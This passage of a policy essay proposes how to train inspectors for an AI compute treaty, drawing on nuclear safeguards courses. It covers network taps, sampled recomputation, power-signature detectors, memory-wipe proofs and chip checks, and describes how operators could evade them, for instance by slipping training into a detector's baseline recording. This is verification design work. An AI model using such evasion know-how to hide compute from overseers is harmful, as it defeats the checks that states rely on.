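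4. Count for long enough. Radioactive decay is random, so a peak with N counts has an uncertainty of about √N. A hundred counts give an uncertainty of 10%, and 10,000 counts give 1% but take a hundred times as long.
5. Allow for shielding. Steel and lead absorb low-energy gamma rays more than high-energy ones, so a missing peak doesn't prove that the isotope is missing.
6. Estimate the amount. Few gamma rays escape from the middle of a dense lump, so for plutonium the trainee would turn to a neutron counter or measure the heat.

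To prepare trainees for step 5, instructors put a radioactive source in the middle of cans filled with sand or plastic, and the trainees see how the filling changes the reading. Instructors also display detectors with the casing cut away.

### Learning from the people who built the instruments

The instructors include people who developed the instruments or still work on them, so they can explain strange readings that the manual doesn't cover. While waiting for a detector to finish counting, the inspectors being trained tell the instructors about problems they have met in the field, so the laboratory's researchers know what to work on next. Some participants later joined the Los Alamos safeguards group.

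About 25 Los Alamos employees also took jobs at the IAEA in the ten years to 2016. Bill Geist, who ran the training at the time, had spent three years in Vienna as an expert on instrument training. All three articles on the programme come from Los Alamos or its staff, so they are better evidence of how the programme works than of how accurately inspectors measure afterwards.

The IAEA depends on one country for this training. The United States funds much of the laboratory's safeguards work and the salaries of most of the experts it lends. Because the introductory class runs only once a year, a frozen budget or a visa dispute could delay a whole intake of inspectors.

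Such dependence would be worse for an AI treaty, because the United States would be one of the main countries that inspectors had to check. The IAEA does not inspect American nuclear weapons, so the United States gains little by knowing exactly what IAEA inspectors can detect. But if an American laboratory taught every AI inspector, the American government could find out which forms of cheating they had practised detecting and use a different one.

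An AI inspectorate could have several training sites, because many more places can buy a rack of AI chips than can let a class handle plutonium. Good teachers may be harder to find. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* appeals for people with networking, hardware and security skills to help build the taps, and time they spent teaching would delay that work.

Nobody has yet taught a measurement course for AI inspectors. It could cover five techniques in two weeks, with practical work on each.

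### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing between machines. The copy would reveal the operator's secrets to inspectors, so engineers propose to leave it with the operator and give inspectors only its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Inspectors can't read the copy from its hash. Changing even one letter of a file produces a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so the operator can't alter the copy later without getting caught.

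*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later pick some of the traffic and ask the operator to show which declared work produced it. A secret training run would require bringing in data or sending out a finished model, and no declared work would account for that traffic. The operator could still have a disk carried out of the building, so inspectors would also have to monitor the entrances and exits.

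Neither side would trust a tap the other had built. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests having several very simple devices from different supply chains calculate the same hash and compare results. Cankaya would treat any digital device from the other side as untrusted, even after an inspection.

Trainees could start with the simplest kind of tap, a splitter that sends part of the light in a glass-fibre cable down a second fibre. If it diverts 30%, the receiver gets at most 70% of the light, and the trainee uses a meter to check that this is enough. They would then hash a stretch of traffic, change one character in the stored copy and see that its hash no longer matches. The instructor should leave one cable in the rack untapped without telling the trainees, to see whether they notice, because even perfect records of the other cables would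 miss forbidden traffic sent through that one.

### Recomputing a sample

Once the operator has committed to a record, inspectors can rerun parts of it. Suppose an operator divides the record of a training run into segments, each running from one saved checkpoint to the next, and a fraction f of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, and k such segments are all honest with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

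detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 1% and a detection probability of 95%, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is about 298.1, so the inspectors need 299 segments.

| Share of segments that is false | Segments for 95% detection | Segments for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

This version of the sampling formula assumes a very large number of segments. If there are only a few thousand, the formula for counting chips gives a somewhat smaller sample.

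The trainees would next work out how long it takes to rerun those 299 segments. The training run in the earlier worked example took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If it is divided into 10,000 segments, 299 of them make up about 3% of the run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, each achieving 40% of 10^15 operations a second, would need 31 days to rerun them. If the run is divided into 100,000 shorter segments, rerunning 299 takes only three days, but the operator has to store 100,000 checkpoints. Each is at least 800 gigabytes (400 billion weights at two bytes per weight), for a total of at least 80 petabytes. A class could argue about how many segments to require, since the operator pays for the storage and the inspectorate pays for the computing.

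An honest rerun may still give slightly different numbers. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do trillions of additions, and different chips or software versions may do them in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small differences can grow. Shorter segments leave fewer steps for them to grow.

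In inference, a tiny rounding difference can change one word of an answer, and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by feeding the operator's answer back through the declared model. The verifier measures how far the answer departs from what that model should have produced with the declared settings and random seed, then decides whether rounding alone could explain the gap. The verifier can sometimes get an exact match if the operator records details such as how many requests the chip processed together.

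Otherwise the inspectors need a tolerance, and small error rates add up over hundreds of segments. Suppose that an honest segment falls outside the tolerance once in a hundred times. An honest operator would then have a 95% chance of failing at least one of the 299 checks, which is the same as the chance of catching the cheat. If the tolerance rejects one honest segment in a thousand, 26% of honest operators would still fail a check. The inspectorate could decide to investigate only after two failures, which would bring that figure down to about 4%. But it would also reduce the chance of catching a cheat who falsified 1% of the segments from about 96% to 84%. (It is 96% with one failure because a cheat's honest segments can also fail by accident.)

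Trainees should find their own tolerance by rerunning the same segment on several machines before they see any suspicious record. Cankaya recommends testing the whole system to learn which faults are common, since a mismatch could also come from a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software.

### Power measurement

Training shows up in power data because it repeats the same cycle, whereas answering questions (inference) loads the chip less regularly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector trained only on the permitted work, which was inference and idling, flagged anything else. Kimpson tried to hide training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained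 training. It also caught all 188 short episodes hidden within a day's recording, typically after three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, those 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of inference, and the chip was idle for the rest.

Two earlier studies each trained a detector on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson reports that the detectors were right 97% and 98% of the time, but that detection fell as low as 48% and 43% when the work was disguised using a diluted form of a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. One of the studies raised detection again by using a second test. Kimpson did not try the diluted method.

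The most useful part of Kimpson's work for a course is how the detector fails. It needs a recording of permitted work for comparison, and the operator controls the chip while inspectors make that recording. If the recording leaves out a permitted task, the alarm goes off whenever the chip does that task, so inspectors soon notice. But Kimpson also slipped 90 seconds of training into the half-hour recording that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed the best-hidden training entirely and raised no false alarms to warn inspectors. It still flagged ordinary training, so it would have seemed to work in a simple test.

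Trainees could work in pairs, with one playing the operator and trying to spoil the recording. The other would check whether the detector still worked by testing it on training hidden nearly as well as real covert training would be. They should also record over several days, because a detector based on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. Kimpson has published the data, so a university could teach the analysis now without owning an H200. Students would still need a real server to learn how to fit the sensor.

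### Proof that memory is empty

A secret training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere. If inspectors could make an operator overwrite all of a server's memory at unpredictable times, the run would lose its progress unless someone had saved a copy elsewhere. The inspectors would need proof that the memory had been overwritten, because the operator could fake it.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes one way to check that a server's memory doesn't hold a secret model. Inspectors send a starting number, which the server uses to calculate enough filler data to occupy the whole memory. They then ask for the values at random positions and allow a thousandth of a second for each reply. A server that has stored all the filler can look each value up, but if a secret model occupies some of the positions, the server must recalculate the values missing from them. The processor in Amodo's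 test could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in the time allowed, so Amodo designed the filler to make each missing value take at least 65,536 steps.

The sampling formula also applies to checks on memory erasure. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that a server rack must erase more than 99.99% of its memory to be sure of destroying a saved model, and doubts that this is achievable. If a rack holds 500 terabytes, which is Amodo's figure, the remaining 0.01% is 50 gigabytes, enough for a model with 25 billion weights. Inspectors would need to ask 29,956 random questions for a 95% chance of detecting an unerased portion that small. The answers would take about half a minute at a thousandth of a second each, but the inspectors would have to calculate the correct answers beforehand.

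Filling the memory takes far longer. Amodo estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, or over 24 hours if the disks are included. The disk in its test was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160. Amodo corrected its first published times, which had left out part of the security requirement. An instructor could give a class the faulty version and ask them to find the mistake.

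Trainees could practise the method cheaply on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Amodo first tried the method on one and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Each trainee could have a Raspberry Pi containing a secret file, which some of them would try to save from the wipe.

### Checking that a chip is what its label says

An inspector could time a standard calculation on a chip. If the chip is slower than its data sheet says, it may be an older model with a false label. But cheaters are more likely to pass off a powerful chip as a weak one, and they can slow it down during the test. Inspectors should therefore open some of the devices and compare the size and markings of the silicon with a genuine sample.

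Inspectors could use a physically unclonable function to check whether someone has swapped a chip since their last visit. This is a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences, so they vary even between chips of the same design. The inspector records some responses on the first visit and checks on the next that the chip still gives the same ones. Cankaya considers such circuits useful but would not rely on them alone against a capable state. The tools for comparing scans of a chip with its design still need development, according to Baker and colleagues, so a general course could at most demonstrate them.

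In the last two days, trainees could combine the techniques on an unknown server, much as the Los Alamos class did with the unknown container. The operator would declare that the server had spent the week on inference. In one version, this would be true. In another, the server would also have trained a model at night. In a third, the declaration would be true, but a software update would have spoiled the numerical match. The trainees would have to say which version they had or explain why they couldn't tell. Instructors would need new ways to disguise the training run every year, because an operator can rewrite a program as soon as inspectors learn to recognise it, whereas plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whoever owns it.

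### What Amodo's pilot has shown

The closest thing to a working version of these methods is a pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo describes it as a recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 servers. Amodo does not appear to have published results for the whole system, so people outside the project can't tell how often it detects a false declaration or wrongly flags an honest operator.

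The memory test and Kimpson's power study have both produced results and are good material for a course, but neither shows that the methods would work on a large cluster whose owner was trying to defeat them. The memory test's GB200 times are extrapolated from smaller hardware. Kimpson's study used a single H200 that Amodo hosts and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The hidden training in that study did not adapt to the detector.

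According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for these ideas, Amodo graded the 17 lines of engineering work that its approach still needs. Four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track and one was uncertain. Those numbers add up to 18, so there is a mistake somewhere, but most of the work was clearly not going to plan.

A pilot based on DiFR would also reveal more about inference than about training, where errors build up from step to step. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Until then, a course would have to teach on prototypes and replace its equipment often.

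### Where to hold the course

No laboratory has the position in AI that Los Alamos had in nuclear measurement in 1973. These are the main candidates:

| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory with a supercomputer | Large clusters and staff who run them every day | Other users want the computing time, and one state controls access |
| AI security institute | Knows how to test advanced models | May have few hardware engineers |
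| University | Can admit foreign students and publish its methods | Usually has small clusters |
| Chip maker | Employs the people who designed the chips | Sells to the companies that inspectors would check |
| Two matching sites in rival states | Each side can examine the equipment and lessons | Costs twice as much and needs a political agreement |

Chip makers' engineers are the closest equivalent to the Los Alamos instructors, but the companies might not want to teach foreign inspectors the weaknesses of their own products, so it would be better to borrow the engineers for a few lessons than to let the companies run the course. A national laboratory would be the natural choice for training American inspectors. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that government bodies test ways of protecting model weights in a government facility, and that facility could also house a rack for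 teaching. Using a national laboratory to train an international inspectorate, however, would recreate the dependence on one country.

A university could start soonest. All five techniques can be taught on a few servers, and nobody has shown that the newest ones work on anything larger. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes a small precedent, a research stream whose fellows study how information leaks from a data-centre chip fitted with sensors. Lucid Computing might also take trainees on its testbed. A university could cover part of the cost as Los Alamos does, by selling places to auditors and data-centre staff.

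If the United States and China seriously pursue an agreement, they should build two matching sites. In 1988, before their governments ratified limits on the size of nuclear tests, American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion at each other's test sites to check whether their methods worked. Teaching between rival countries is also possible, since Los Alamos created a course for China's nuclear authority in 2023.

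Trainees at the two AI sites could rerun the same segment and compare the results, which would give both governments the same evidence on how much the numbers can differ when nobody has cheated. If American export rules kept the newest chips out of the Chinese site, the differences would probably be larger, but inspectors would face the same problem in the field. The sites could later serve as the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues say real recomputation would require, since both governments would already have had years to check the equipment.

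## Clearances, confidentiality and access

Even a trainee who has mastered every instrument needs permission to use it inside someone else's data centre. There are four kinds of permission, granted by different bodies, though people often call any of them "clearance".

| Permission | Who grants it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| National clearance | A government | The person may see that government's classified information |
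| Inspectorate vetting | The inspectorate | The person may hold the post and handle its confidential files |
| Host acceptance | The inspected state | This named person may inspect on its territory |
| Company permission | An operator or AI developer | The person may see certain trade secrets, usually under a contract |

China could turn away an American engineer even if she held a Top Secret clearance and had passed the inspectorate's vetting. Today, company permission matters most, because private evaluators have no legal right to enter. Under a treaty, companies would not be signatories, so each state would need a law requiring its companies to admit inspectors.

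### How states refuse inspectors

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the director general proposes each inspector to the state by name, with the person's qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it refuses, the IAEA must propose someone else. A state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, which decides what to do.

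This is a weak safeguard against abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The IAEA said they made up about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it.

Later treaties made it harder for states to delay the approval of inspectors by not responding. Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to object after it acknowledges the list of proposed inspectors. Once it has received notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove an accepted inspector from the team for that inspection. Both treaties also require states to issue multiple-entry visas within about a month, so that a state can't quietly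 block an inspector by delaying the visa.

An AI treaty should copy these rules, but some training would still be wasted on inspectors whom states later reject. Suppose the United States and China each rejected a fifth of the proposed inspectors, independently of each other. Only 64% could then work in both countries, and the inspectorate would have to train 78 people to have about 50. It should propose names during the introductory course, before it pays for instrument training. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation on its own. That would be too harsh for a single rejected name, but a treaty could let each state reject a fixed share without giving reasons and require reasons for any further rejections.

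### Secrecy and managed access

The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on duty. The standard safeguards agreement also lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises. Inspectors can examine it there again, but the IAEA holds no copy. The same arrangement would suit a data centre's floor plans and wiring diagrams.

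Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The director general can discipline anyone who breaks the agreement and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them, if one is willing to act. The OPCW is not liable for the damage.

Managed access protects secrets during a visit. Under the Additional Protocol, a host can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons. However, the arrangements must still let the IAEA do what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

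The Chemical Weapons Convention lists what a host may do during a challenge inspection:

- take sensitive papers out of offices
- cover displays and equipment
- log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals that the treaty covers
- have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

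A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way.

Some of these measures would work in a data centre. The operator could cover an unusual cooling system while inspectors counted the chips beside it. But logging off the computers could hide the training run the inspectors had come to check, whereas in a chemical plant it hides only incidental information. An AI treaty would need its own list of measures, and trainees would have to learn which ones would still let them find out what they needed to know.

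An AI treaty would also have to deal with exemptions. As a nuclear weapon state, the United States does not have to accept full IAEA safeguards. Its Additional Protocol covers only civilian facilities and excludes activities of direct national security significance, and the United States decides when and where managed access applies, according to NTI (2021). This hardly hinders the IAEA's work, because its task is not to find out whether the United States has nuclear weapons. The same exemption would be a major loophole in an AI treaty, since a government could call any large training run a matter of national security.

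### Why one country's clearances are not enough

Each government grants security clearances to protect its own secrets and judges loyalty by its own standards. The United States gives them only to its citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. If an international inspectorate required an American clearance, the US government would in effect choose the staff, and it could end an inspector's career by withdrawing the clearance. China would reasonably see such inspectors as American agents. Inspectors also could not each get a clearance from every member state, because few governments would clear a rival's citizen. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

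The inspectorate would therefore have to do its own vetting. It could check a recruit's identity, employment history, debts, shares in AI companies and links to governments, and repeat the check every few years. With no intelligence service, it would miss some well-prepared spies, so it would also have to limit what any one inspector could learn.

National teams do need clearances, for example when their own intelligence agencies brief them on suspected secret sites. The US government publishes average processing times every quarter. In late 2024, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months from start to finish and a Secret clearance took four to five months, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Waiting times have changed a lot from year to year, so course planners should use the latest quarter's figures.

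Suppose recruits apply for a Top Secret clearance on the first day of the 14-week course described earlier and go straight on to two weeks of measurement. If the clearance takes 35 weeks, it arrives 19 weeks after they finish both. A class of thirty would wait about 11 person-years in total. They could use the time to analyse countries from public information, as some IAEA staff do every day.

Some recruits will also wait longer than the average for a clearance. If each recruit has a 90% chance of being cleared by a certain date, the chance that all thirty are cleared by then is only 4%. Instructors should therefore teach any classified lessons several times, to small groups, and keep the rest of the course unclassified. The government can also grant interim clearances while it finishes an investigation, though these do not give access to every file.

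### What an inspector could take away

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors at first have ongoing physical access to AI chips. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak sensitive information.

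A model's weights may be the most valuable secret in such a facility. Anyone who copies them has the finished model, whereas a thief with the drawings of an enrichment plant still has to build it. At 800 gigabytes, the model in the earlier worked example would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors should therefore bring in nothing that can store or send data and should use recorders that stay on the site. If the host let out one megabyte a day for their reports, smuggling out the model that way would take about 2,200 years.

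That limit does nothing to protect ideas, so a host has to control what inspectors see as well as what they carry. A page might be enough to describe a better training method, and an inspector could remember it. Chip designs can be stolen either as files or as ideas. The full layout is a very large file, but an engineer who saw a few details might understand how a rival had solved a problem.

Inspectors eventually return home, and some would probably join AI developers or government programmes. In the earlier illustration, about seven of fifty left each year. A five-year duty of secrecy would outlast many AI secrets because methods change quickly, but it would be hard to enforce against someone whose government wanted the information.

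Iraq is sometimes cited as a country that learned IAEA methods from the inside. The claim comes mainly from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s. He wrote that Iraqis had worked at the IAEA, one of them as an inspector, and that what they learned helped Iraq hide its weapons programme. This is plausible, since the IAEA recruits from many countries, but Hamza's reliability is disputed. Former colleagues accused him of exaggerating his own role, and he wrongly claimed before the 2003 war that Iraq still had an active nuclear weapons programme.

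Iraq also had little need of an insider, since its officials could see which buildings inspectors visited and knew they were not allowed into the others. The case shows that a state can learn an inspectorate's routine, but it is weak evidence that former staff were decisive.

An AI inspectorate should assume that every state knows what its introductory course teaches. It can still keep some details secret, such as which racks a team will choose, the exact tolerance for a rerun and the newest tricks its experts can detect. Inspectors should learn these only when they need them.

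### When teaching counts as exporting

A lesson can break export law even if no equipment leaves the country. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the foreign national's country. Showing a foreign national a machine can count as a release if they can learn the controlled technology by looking at it. Releases to US permanent residents are exempt.

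Whether an instructor needs a licence depends on the technology and the student's nationality. The regulations do not cover published information or what a university teaches in its regular catalogue courses. An instructor could therefore explain a chip's public data sheet to a class of mixed nationalities without a licence. But an engineer from a chip maker might need one to show the same class an unpublished layout and explain how to find a back door in it.

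The rules also change quickly. In January 2025 the US government announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and four months later it said it would rescind them. China has a similar export control law, which applies when Chinese citizens or companies provide controlled items to foreigners, so a Chinese instructor could face the same problem with American trainees.

The simplest approach is to teach from published material and openly available models, which would cover most of the syllabus described earlier. A school could teach the remaining lessons to each nationality separately, but then neither side would know what the other's inspectors had learned. A better option is for the treaty to require each party to exempt agreed inspector training from its export rules, with a list of the technology that instructors may show. Los Alamos has taught foreign inspectors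 for decades, so secrecy laws need not rule out such a course.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

No treaty inspector has yet worked inside an AI developer, but private evaluators have started to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without editorial control, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). In October the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's.

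*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories that it set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

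Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under terms that allowed much heavier cuts. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

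A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the cuts. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to hand over the full report or the missing information, because it could help other AI developers to move faster. White (2026) accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A government relying on a treaty would be in a similar position to the committee if it received only an inspector's conclusions. It might accept conclusions alone from an inspectorate it trusted, but probably not from an evaluator its rival had chosen.

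Treaty inspectors would also need some of the information that companies want to keep secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company could not publish for commercial reasons. An inspector would need that information to check the size of a training run.

In November, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

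Two of the assessors have published detailed terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table combines these with the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six people | Six weeks |
| Access | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
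| What OpenAI may cut | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | How cuts affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a statement | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether cuts affected its conclusions |

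The rule on employees would badly weaken a treaty inspection. If an engineer admitted to a hidden training run, the inspectors could not report it unless the host confirmed it or they found other proof. Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them without the company's advance approval, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that assessors had no access to the company's internal messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

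A treaty could borrow a better idea from Transluce, whose full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board even if OpenAI cuts the public version. Two states could set up a small joint commission to review all the evidence and tell both governments whether it supports the finding. Its members would learn many secrets, so each state would have to approve the other's members by name.

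These arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get access like that of employees, but Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. A treaty inspector would need rights that a host cannot narrow two months after promising them. The assessments are still good course material. Instructors could give trainees METR's list of missing evidence and ask which conclusions they would be willing to sign without it.

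### Limiting what inspectors learn

If an inspectorate put every inspector through the strictest vetting and gave them all full access, planning would be easy because any of them could go anywhere, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking a serious secret in any year. The chance of at least one leak in seven years is then 83% if fifty inspectors have access and 24% if only eight do.

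This is the main argument for tiered access, in which most inspectors count chips and check seals while a small group examines code, training records or chip designs. The calculation makes tiers look safer than they are, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the eight. A host could also block the most important work by refusing those eight, and an inspection could stall if two of them were ill. The inspectorate should therefore train substitutes and vet them to the same level.

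Engineers would prefer tools that reveal only whether a check passed. Britain and Norway built such a prototype for checking nuclear warheads. It measures the radiation from a closed container and shows a green light if it finds the right kind of plutonium and a red light if it doesn't. Nobody sees the measurements, which might give away the warhead's design. For AI, a cluster that both sides trusted could rerun part of a declared training run and report only whether the results matched.

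Such a tool moves the problem of trust from the inspector to the device. The host must believe that the device does not leak, and the inspectors must believe that the host has not rigged it to show green. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A red light could also be caused by either a secret run or a software update, and someone would have to look at the data to find out which.

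An early inspectorate should start with tiered access and replace human access with tools as those tools are shown to be reliable. Most routine checks would then end with a simple yes. If a tool reported a mismatch, two or three members of the small group would examine the data in a room that the host controlled and take nothing out. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would keep inspectors out of most companies.

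### Training escorts and national authorities

The inspected side needs training too. Its escorts meet the inspectors, take them to the places they have a right to see, answer questions and protect everything outside the inspection's scope. Escorts who know too little about the treaty may refuse a legitimate request and make a compliant site appear to be violating the treaty, or they may let inspectors photograph something unrelated to the inspection.

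The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Its staff inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors at American ones. An AI programme could likewise train escorts and inspectors together on treaty rights and managed access, then have them swap roles. An inspector who has practised hiding a cooling design will better understand why a host hesitates. Escorts would also need separate lessons, closed to inspectors, on their own sites' secrets.

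A national authority supports the escorts, gathers information from operators and sends the state's declarations to the inspectorate. In nuclear safeguards, the United States and the IAEA run a joint course every two years for the people who keep these records. The first American session was in Richland, Washington, in 1979. According to the NNSA, 35 people from 30 countries attended the twentieth, which lasted two weeks at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the course by then had about 500 graduates from 50 countries.

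Participants learn how to set up and run a national accounting system and what IAEA inspectors do on a visit. They attend lectures and instrument demonstrations, study cases and work through tabletop exercises. The NNSA's account gives attendance but no measure of whether declarations improved afterwards. The NNSA and the IAEA have also developed a program that uses simple questionnaires to help users work out what they must declare under the Additional Protocol. Users need to know their own nuclear work but not the details of the protocol.

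An AI version could be a two-week course for officials and data-centre operators together. In the first week, they would prepare a declaration for an invented company with several sites, rented capacity and chips away for repair. In the second, they would answer a mock inspectorate's questions about the declaration, correct its mistakes and plan managed access for a visit. The inspectorate should teach them the rules and the standard checks, but not its newest methods of detecting fraud.

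This training would be worth the money because, under the sampling formula, an honest operator who has recorded the wrong location for 100 of 10,000 chips is as likely to fail the check as a cheat who has removed 100. Each such mistake takes up inspectors' time and makes it more believable when a cheat blames missing chips on a recording error.

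## How arms control bodies run mock inspections

Inspectors and escorts can study the rules of managed access separately, but they have to practice together to learn how to apply them. In a mock inspection, some participants play the inspectors and others play the host, while exercise staff hide evidence and observe. New IAEA inspectors do one at a power reactor at the end of their introductory course. The CTBTO, which prepares inspectors for the nuclear test-ban treaty, has held three much larger ones, lasting weeks and involving about 200 people or more.

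### What a classroom leaves out

Inspectors in the field have to decide which facts to look for, and they never have time to look for all of them, whereas a classroom problem usually supplies the facts students need. In 2014 the CTBTO sent 40 inspectors to search 1,000 square kilometres of Jordan for signs of an invented nuclear explosion. They had about a month, although the treaty would allow up to 130 days, and they worked 12 to 14 hours a day. Mackby (2015), a technical observer at the exercise, describes it in detail in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*

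In a real inspection, the evidence would also have been disappearing. An underground nuclear explosion releases xenon-133, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 5.24 days. The supposed explosion took place on 28 October, and the inspectors had their strongest results by 2 December. By then only about 1% of the original xenon-133 would have been left, so a team that spent its first two weeks in the wrong valley might have found nothing.

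The host makes the inspectors' work harder by arguing, delaying and closing off places. It will also attack their report. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors state what they found, and the member states decide whether a nuclear explosion took place. If an inspector writes anything that goes beyond the findings, the host can use it as a reason to dismiss the rest of the report.

### The parts of a mock inspection

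The Jordan exercise is a good model for building a mock inspection because it had every part one needs. Organisers start with a scenario, which sets out what really happened in the invented world. Experts from seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, wrote the one for Jordan. The task force behind it began work two years ahead and considered 150 possible locations. In the story, a magnitude 4 tremor and a trace of xenon lead a country called Alluvia to accuse its neighbour, Maridia, of a secret nuclear test. Only the people who ran the exercise knew that Maridia was guilty.

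The host then needs a false or incomplete account. Maridia said the tremor was one of the region's many earthquakes. It attributed the xenon to a factory making medical isotopes, and later blamed radioactive iodine on a spill during a groundwater study. A good false account plausibly explains each piece of evidence, so inspectors have to look for evidence that none of the explanations covers. In an exercise based on declarations, the staff would instead write a declaration with something missing.

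About 25 people played the Maridian side, fewer than a real state would send. One of them, Charles Carrigan, came from the American laboratory that had developed the inspectors' soil-gas sampler, so he knew what it could do. The role players used small incidents well. When an inspector wiped a pipe for traces without asking, the pipe's cap fell off in his hand, and the senior Maridian threatened to keep the team away from the site. Once the inspectors took an interest in an old quarry, Maridia declared it a restricted area on security grounds.

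The exercise staff included a control team, which kept the inspection within the scenario and could introduce new events, and a separate evaluation team, which recorded how well everyone performed. Members of both teams accompanied the inspectors and hosts in the field, wearing different colours so that everyone could tell the staff from the players.

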